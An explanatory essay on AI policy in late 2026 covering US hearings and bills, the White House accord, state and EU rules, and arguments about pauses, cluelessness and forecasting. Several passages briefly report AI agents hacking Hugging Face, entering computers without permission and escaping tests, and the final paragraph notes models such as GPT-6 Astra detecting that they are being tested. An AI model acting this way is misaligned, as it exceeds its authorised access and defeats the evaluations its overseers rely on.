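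Several people resigned from AI companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Such departures draw public attention and may encourage lawmakers to act. They also leave the companies without some of the people most likely to object to the next risky decision, and neither company appears to have cut back on training because these two left.

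In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent questions of his own. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* notes that by then Anthropic and Meta had reported breaches by their own agents. Altman declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage that their systems cause, and the senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a non-profit sued OpenAI in California for an injunction against its agents entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", but an injunction, unlike a hearing, would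 be legally binding on the company.

The White House chose an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, including controls against unintended hacking, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord sets no limit on compute, capability or release dates, though IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or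 regulations" over time.

Trump's only compulsory instruction that day was an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that this stretches "superintelligence" beyond its usual industry meaning to cover today's AI.

Congress is considering bills on frontier models but has passed no new law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" that shut a model down rapidly, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin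 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither bill would cap training. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They can investigate without the president's approval, and Lau and colleagues quote Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, promising a great many subpoenas. It is uncertain whether they will agree on an AI law. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

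### Which rules bind developers

| Measure | Standing in early December 2026 | Effect so far on compute, training or release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None visible |
| FRONTIER Act, kill-switch bill | Proposals | None |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | None visible; it requires disclosure |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | None visible; regulators can restrict sales |
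| Local data centre moratoria | Binding where towns have passed them | Delayed or moved some construction |
| June order on Anthropic's strongest models | Binding for 18 days | Took two models off the market |

The June order had a more direct effect on release than any other measure. It came from national security officials, more than a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. So far the federal government has used its power over releases to restrict foreign access, and has left developers to decide whether a model is safe.

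California's law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to delay anything. Its strength depends on embarrassment and on lawsuits if a company breaks its published plan.

The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which are those, like GPT-6 Astra, that people can use for many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in its flotation, but losing its European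 customers would cost it far more.

The Commission has not yet used these powers against a frontier developer. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within weeks, over agents that escaped from tests. According to The Next Web (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which would mean it doesn't cover this kind of testing. If they are right, Europe can keep a finished agent out of its market but can't regulate the stage of development at which the attack on Hugging Face happened.

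### Attempts to weaken or override the laws

Opponents of AI regulation have lost most of the open votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then the federal government has tried other ways to limit those laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor an agency can annul a state law.

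The pressure still worked in two states. After xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado, its legislature replaced a 2024 law on AI in important decisions about people with a weaker one, before any court had ruled. Utah's case matters more for agents. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed that companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

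As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could also have displaced such laws, because it would have stopped states from adding duties in the areas that California's law and Fiefia's bill both cover. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, published an outline that would instead let stronger state laws stand. The new text isn't out, and lawyers could argue for years over whether a state law is "stronger" than the federal one.

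In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The proposal left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place.

### Who pushes the other way

Technology companies want one national standard and say that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive for them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for them, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill this year, but he signed it.

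The China argument has had more effect than the lobbying because it persuades the president. It carries less weight with the public in polls about priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Economic worries could become the stronger brake on regulation. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data centre construction has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money buys imported equipment. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. On those figures, slower construction would do modest damage to growth, but a fall in share prices reduces savers' wealth the same day. Two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%.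 Reuters listed the prospect of Democrats slowing construction among investors' worries, along with doubts about financing and returns. A governor who freezes data centre construction may be blamed for a fall in share prices that had several causes.

### Whether talk of inevitability discourages opposition

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies' power, argued in 2025 that the way people talk about AI protects it from challenge. If everyone believes that AGI is coming, and that if one company doesn't build it another will, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. The same belief attracts investment and lets companies describe current harms, such as emissions, as necessary for a future solution. In the institute's view, both enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction portray AI as all-powerful, encourage the idea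 of a race with China, and reduce the debate to whether to go faster or slower.

The institute relied partly on the "shallowness" of the models of the time, and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That part of the argument is weaker now that agents have improved a great deal. But the political claim doesn't depend on the technical one, because talk of inevitability could discourage opposition whether or not the technology is powerful.

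The evidence on that claim is mixed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans expected developers to build expert-level AI, yet nearly three quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. Expecting a technology evidently doesn't stop people from wanting rules for it. Warnings of extinction also did not only help the industry in 2026, since Hawley cited them in his letter to OpenAI.

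Resignation may instead affect what people think they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who expects self-driving lorries to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Residents can oppose a data centre at a planning meeting, but there is no such meeting for a training run. This could help explain why so much of the opposition has targeted data centres, where it has the least effect on agents.

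Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does open-ended ones. They reject both the defence of the status quo and the expectation that superintelligence will remake society. They want institutional reform and better defences throughout society, which they call the most neglected protection against AI's risks.

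On this view, the public can influence much that counts of chips and training runs don't measure. Hospitals, courts, insurers and employers decide how much agents may do, and law shapes those decisions through liability, licensing and procurement. Opposition could therefore change how agents affect society without delaying their development.

The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for that position. It happened without any hospital, employer or other slow-moving organisation having to adopt the agents. The company testing them had not yet decided to release them. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them, which supports the case for resilience, but rules on how customers use AI would not have applied.

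## Whether anyone can predict the effect of intervening

When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, critics quickly pointed to effects other than safety. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer that he says is about six months behind the leaders. He said that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market under a freeze. Four customers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

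A slowdown meant to make AI safer could also leave a few companies in control of it. Whether the result would be better overall is much harder to predict than how long the delay would last, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can predict it.

### Effects too tangled to add up

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman out of pity. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman thinks everyone is in the bandit's position, which philosophers call cluelessness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument. Many important acts, and a great many trivial ones, affect which people are later born. Those people's acts affect who is born after them, and so on, so people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of what they do.

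Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the unforeseen effects don't simply cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and that can change which child somebody conceives that day. Suppose the help has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the help itself and as likely to be good as bad. Their sum will typically be about 80 times as large as the help, in either direction, and the chance that helping turns out for the best is 50.4%.

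Greaves doesn't find this troubling. A murderous dictator could just as plausibly result from not helping the old lady as from helping her. The unforeseen effects therefore add nothing to the act's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probability, so the choice depends on the benefit of her crossing safely.

She is more worried by cases with specific arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. For example, charities that hand out bednets against malaria save children's lives cheaply. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments are not symmetrical, so it would be arbitrary to assume that they balance.

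Slowing AI seems to pose the same problem as the bednets, since it could do both good and harm. A delay gives safety researchers time and may let governments build institutions they lack. It may also give a less careful developer the lead, protect the largest companies from competition and postpone cures. Greaves suggests that someone weighing such effects might hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If slowing AI looks better at one end of the range and worse at the other, expected value doesn't settle whether to do it. She allows that the right answer may be to settle on one probability and act on it.

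DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further and argues that equal concern for everyone's welfare, everywhere and for all time, never justifies preferring one action to another. People can't foresee the distant effects of their actions precisely enough to compare them, and reformers keep discovering considerations that make a seemingly good action look bad. DiGiovanni thinks other things still matter, and that people can still avoid lying or look after those around them.

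The argument applies equally to doing nothing, because letting companies race is also a choice and its effects are as hard to predict as a treaty's. Cluelessness therefore gives nobody a reason to leave AI alone. The argument is also much weaker for narrower questions. DiGiovanni accepts that intuitive judgement works where people understand the mechanism and have often succeeded in similar cases. Predicting whether a pause would delay agents partly meets that test, because researchers know roughly how compute, leads and copying affect progress. But nobody has been through a comparable case that would help them judge whether the delay would prevent a catastrophe, so that prediction fails the test.

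### Too early or too late

In 1980, David Collingridge, who taught at Aston University in Britain, described a more practical difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. By the time harm is clear, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

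AI's history partly fits the dilemma. Changing course would have been easy in 2012, when a few university groups led the work on neural networks. By late 2026, companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres. Bengio told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier.

But Bengio also weakens the case that early foresight is impossible. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that years or even decades ago, researchers predicted most of the harms now appearing, and that he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue work he loved. In his account the knowledge was available, at least in outline, but people had reasons to ignore it that better forecasts would not have removed.

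Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers who cite it tend to neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. A system built from many small units is easier to redirect than one that depends on a few huge, specialised and expensive plants, as frontier AI does. Officials can apply this advice without foreseeing what agents will do, because they can know in advance that a decade-long commitment will be hard to undo.

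Reversible policies are safer when their effects are uncertain. Anthropic could end its six-week postponement at any time, whereas a worldwide switch to chips that cannot train models would take years to reverse. But reversible measures are also easy for a company to abandon when its competitors gain ground.

### Whether someone else would do it anyway

An intervention can also have less effect than it appears to because somebody else steps in. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would otherwise have taken the job, the first saved far fewer than 100 lives. This was one of the organisation's founding ideas, but by 2015 it gave the idea less weight because employers often leave a skilled job unfilled when their preferred candidate turns it down.

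How much of the work gets replaced depends on how employers hire. A hospital with a fixed number of posts will fill the vacancy. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that some firms instead hire every qualified person they can find, so anyone who leaves simply makes the firm smaller. Most employers fall in between. In the standard model of a labour market, the share of a leaver's work that goes undone is

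demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity),

where each elasticity measures how strongly employers' demand for workers, or people's willingness to do the job, responds to pay. If demand responds twice as strongly as supply, two thirds of the work goes undone.

AI companies compete fiercely for experienced researchers, so they are more like Kuhn's firms than the hospital. A researcher who leaves the field therefore probably slows their former company, although agents are taking over more of the work each month. A researcher who moves to a competitor may not slow AI development at all.

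Many staff seem to believe they are wholly replaceable. Bengio's essay quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it safe. Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave. The effect of leaving is harder to predict for safety researchers than for other staff, because it removes a cautious voice from the company and may add one outside it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, whoever it employs. If he is right, changing what companies gain by hurrying matters more than replacing individuals.

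### What people can foresee

People can know that a kind of act usually turns out well without tracing every consequence of each act. The philosopher Joanna Burch-Brown makes this reply to Lenman in her 2014 paper *Clues for consequentialists*, arguing from statistical theory that some patterns of action tend to have better results and that people can reasonably adopt them. Dafoe's comparison of history to water also suggests that broad tendencies may be easier to predict than details.

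For AI, the useful measures are those that would help whether agents capable of most skilled work arrive in two years or twenty, such as better security against theft and a working system for reporting accidents. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that people should build the tools for slowing the riskiest capabilities before they need them. Building the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them, so it follows Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

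Even these measures could go wrong. A chip registry would help inspectors enforce a treaty, but it would also help a government that wanted to control who may use AI at all. People can also predict a measure's direct effect correctly and miss its other effects. For example, American export controls limited Chinese chip production, but they probably also encouraged more efficient methods.

### Whether this is an unusually influential time

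If influence varies over time, knowing when to act could matter as much as knowing what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought new technology would soon give people far greater powers to change the world and themselves, and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive.

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, questions whether a given amount of effort does more good now than at any other time. His main doubt is statistical. If humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is 1 in 10,000. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about 1,100 times more likely to appear if this century is the most influential than if it is not. MacAskill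 also notes that knowledge keeps growing, so someone in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have done better to pass resources on to people who understood more.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the starting odds should favour early centuries, because an event that settles the future can happen only once and is more likely to have already happened as time passes. If the starting chance that this century is the decisive one is 1%, the evidence has to be only 11 times more likely in a decisive century than in an ordinary one to raise that chance to 10%. Recent centuries are also unusual. Economic growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy, so growth can't stay this fast for long.

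Someone deciding whether to act on AI now only needs to know whether action in the next few years would achieve more than action later, and can leave the argument about centuries unsettled. Three signs would suggest that earlier action would achieve more.

| Sign of high leverage | Late 2026 | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | About a dozen companies train the strongest models | Cheaper computing, better algorithms, theft of a model |
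| Concentrated chips | Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced ones | New plants elsewhere, better Chinese chips |
| Political attention | Bills, investigations and a US–China dialogue | Other news, or a long spell without accidents |

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, and expects this advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research. Some developers think there is little time left for decisions. Pachocki, of OpenAI, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

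These signs suggest there is more leverage in 2026 than in 2016, when chips and developers were also concentrated but hardly any politicians were interested. More leverage doesn't make it easier to know which intervention would help, though, and it makes mistakes more harmful. Shengjia Zhao, who also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned in his comment that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse.

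### What one company's pause buys

The direct effect of a pause is easier to work out than its long-run value. Suppose the leading company stops improving its models for six weeks, a rival is three weeks behind, and the rival's pace doesn't change. The rival catches up after three weeks and then begins to advance the frontier. The pause has delayed the frontier by three weeks, and when it ends the company that paused is three weeks behind. In general, if rivals keep their pace, the delay equals the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

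Anthropic's six-week postponement of training will delay the frontier by the full six weeks if its nearest rival is two months behind, but not at all if a rival is already level. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because companies don't disclose how strong their unreleased models are.

Rivals' pace may change, though, since they learn from the leader. Lawfare observes that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often pulls its competitors along. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If a leader stops, followers have less to copy. Let *P* be the length of the pause, *g* the lead, and *s* the rival's pace during the pause as a fraction of its usual pace. The delay is then the smaller of *P* and *g* + (1 − *s*)*P*. For a six-week pause and a three-week lead:

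| What the rival does during the pause | Delay to the frontier | Where the company that paused ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Works a third faster | 1 week | 5 weeks behind |
| Keeps its pace | 3 weeks | 3 weeks behind |
| Loses a quarter of its pace | 4.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks behind |
| Loses half its pace | 6 weeks | Level |
| Pauses too | 6 weeks | 3 weeks ahead |

A rival might work faster if customers, staff or investors moved to it. Rodriguez also points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but might fall several months behind if its rival's AI did all the research. The model also leaves out any overhang, which would let the company that paused recover some of the lost time.

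The same formula applies to a joint pause, with *g* as the lead over the strongest developer outside it. The estimates of China's lag in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* imply that American companies acting together could delay the frontier by between half a year and a little over a year, depending on how much Chinese developers still had to copy. Many advocates of slowing want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than any American lead can provide.

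A long pause by one company makes sense mainly if it persuades others to stop. Suppose a company with a three-week lead announces a 26-week pause, and there is a one-in-five chance that its rivals join. The expected delay is 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.6 weeks, and more than two thirds of that comes from the chance that rivals join. If none do, the company ends the pause 23 weeks behind.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause in which the company moves its researchers to safety work and products, and resumes if others don't follow. With a three-week limit, the expected delay is still 7.6 weeks, and in the bad case the company ends up even with its rival. This looks much better than an unconditional pause, but Irving grants that companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were pausing, and that they seldom act on such evidence.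 A rival who knows the pause will end in three weeks also has a reason to wait it out.

People also disagree about when to pause. *How to think about slowing AI* treats a careful company's lead as usable only once and argues for saving it until dangerous systems are close, because a company that uses its lead early can't slow the field later. Lifland would rather pause now, to show China that America is serious. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* also objects that the usual argument against pausing alone ignores most of the possible effects of doing so. The disagreement is largely about how likely rivals are to copy a pause. The evidence from 2026 is thin, because the companies' pauses that year were short and partial and hardly tested whether rivals would match a long one.

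### What followed earlier attempts

People have tried several times to make AI development safer, and their records give some idea of how well they foresaw the results.

**Founding safer companies.** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly to keep Google from controlling advanced AI. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. Both groups of founders meant to make the leading developers more careful.

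A faster race followed. Google had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public, and Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a competitor within ten weeks, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Both companies had held back their chatbots until a rival released one, as the model above predicts.

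Some of the intended influence occurred. Anthropic published rules in 2023 linking its safeguards to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. Nobody can know how things would have gone without these companies. Google might have kept its chatbot private for another year or two, or Meta might have released one with fewer precautions. Still, founding OpenAI probably brought forward the commercial race its founders feared.

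In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk, who incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month. No company announced a pause.

Governments became much more interested in AI that year, and Britain held an international summit on its dangers in November. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so it is unclear how much the letter added. Even the letter's direct effect is hard to establish. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have waited six months anyway for its own reasons.

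State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes from models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. The state could have sued developers who failed to do so. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security.

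Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the disclosure law that now binds the largest developers. Wiblin notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Illinois and New York have also passed AI laws, and that a federal bill Anthropic circulated privately in 2026 would have cancelled most of all three states' laws. The bill Newsom vetoed may have made a milder one easier to pass, or it may have prompted opponents to organise. If he had signed it, its duties would have applied to training as well as release, so OpenAI might have guarded its test systems better before July 2026. But Congress might equally have overridden it by then.

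In each case the planners were right about an immediate effect, such as what rivals would copy or what the public would notice, but poor at predicting how competitors and politicians would respond.

### How well forecasters have done

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on hard mathematics problems. They expected the best model to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

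Forecasters have also overestimated AI since the field's early years. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals are still hiring them. Forecasters have lately underestimated what models can do, but they have often overestimated how quickly work changes as a result.

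Political forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 80,000 predictions from 284 experts over two decades and found that the predictions were barely more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple extrapolation. The superforecasters he later identified did much better, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. He judged that accuracy falls towards chance at around five years.

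Klee, a drug developer, predicted in an essay for a 2022 forecasting prize that a widely reported AI accident would provoke a backlash that delayed AGI by decades, as he thought Three Mile Island had done to nuclear power. Such an accident arguably came in July 2026. The backlash has so far delayed developers by weeks or months, and Chinese officials have not followed Western ones towards restriction, as he expected they would. Less than five months have passed, so the delay could still grow. But he may have credited Three Mile Island with too much, since American reactor orders had been falling for years before it.

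None of these records measures how the future would differ if planners acted, which is what they most need to know. Forecasters can check a prediction about what follows a pause only if somebody pauses, and then nobody can observe the world without one. Estimating the effect by subtracting one forecast from another is also unreliable. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, and forecasters estimate each figure with a typical error of ten percentage points. If the errors are independent, they would get the direction of the effect wrong about 44% of the time. Errors that affect both estimates cancel, so it is better to estimate the effect directly, from the mechanism, than to compare two separate guesses.

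Planners can also depend less on dates by tying rules to what agents can do. A rule that takes effect when agents can do a given share of AI research works whether that happens in 2027 or 2035, while a law timed for 2030 may come too late or restrict models that pose little danger. Capability-based rules need tests that can detect when agents reach the threshold, which is hard when models can often tell they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra could.
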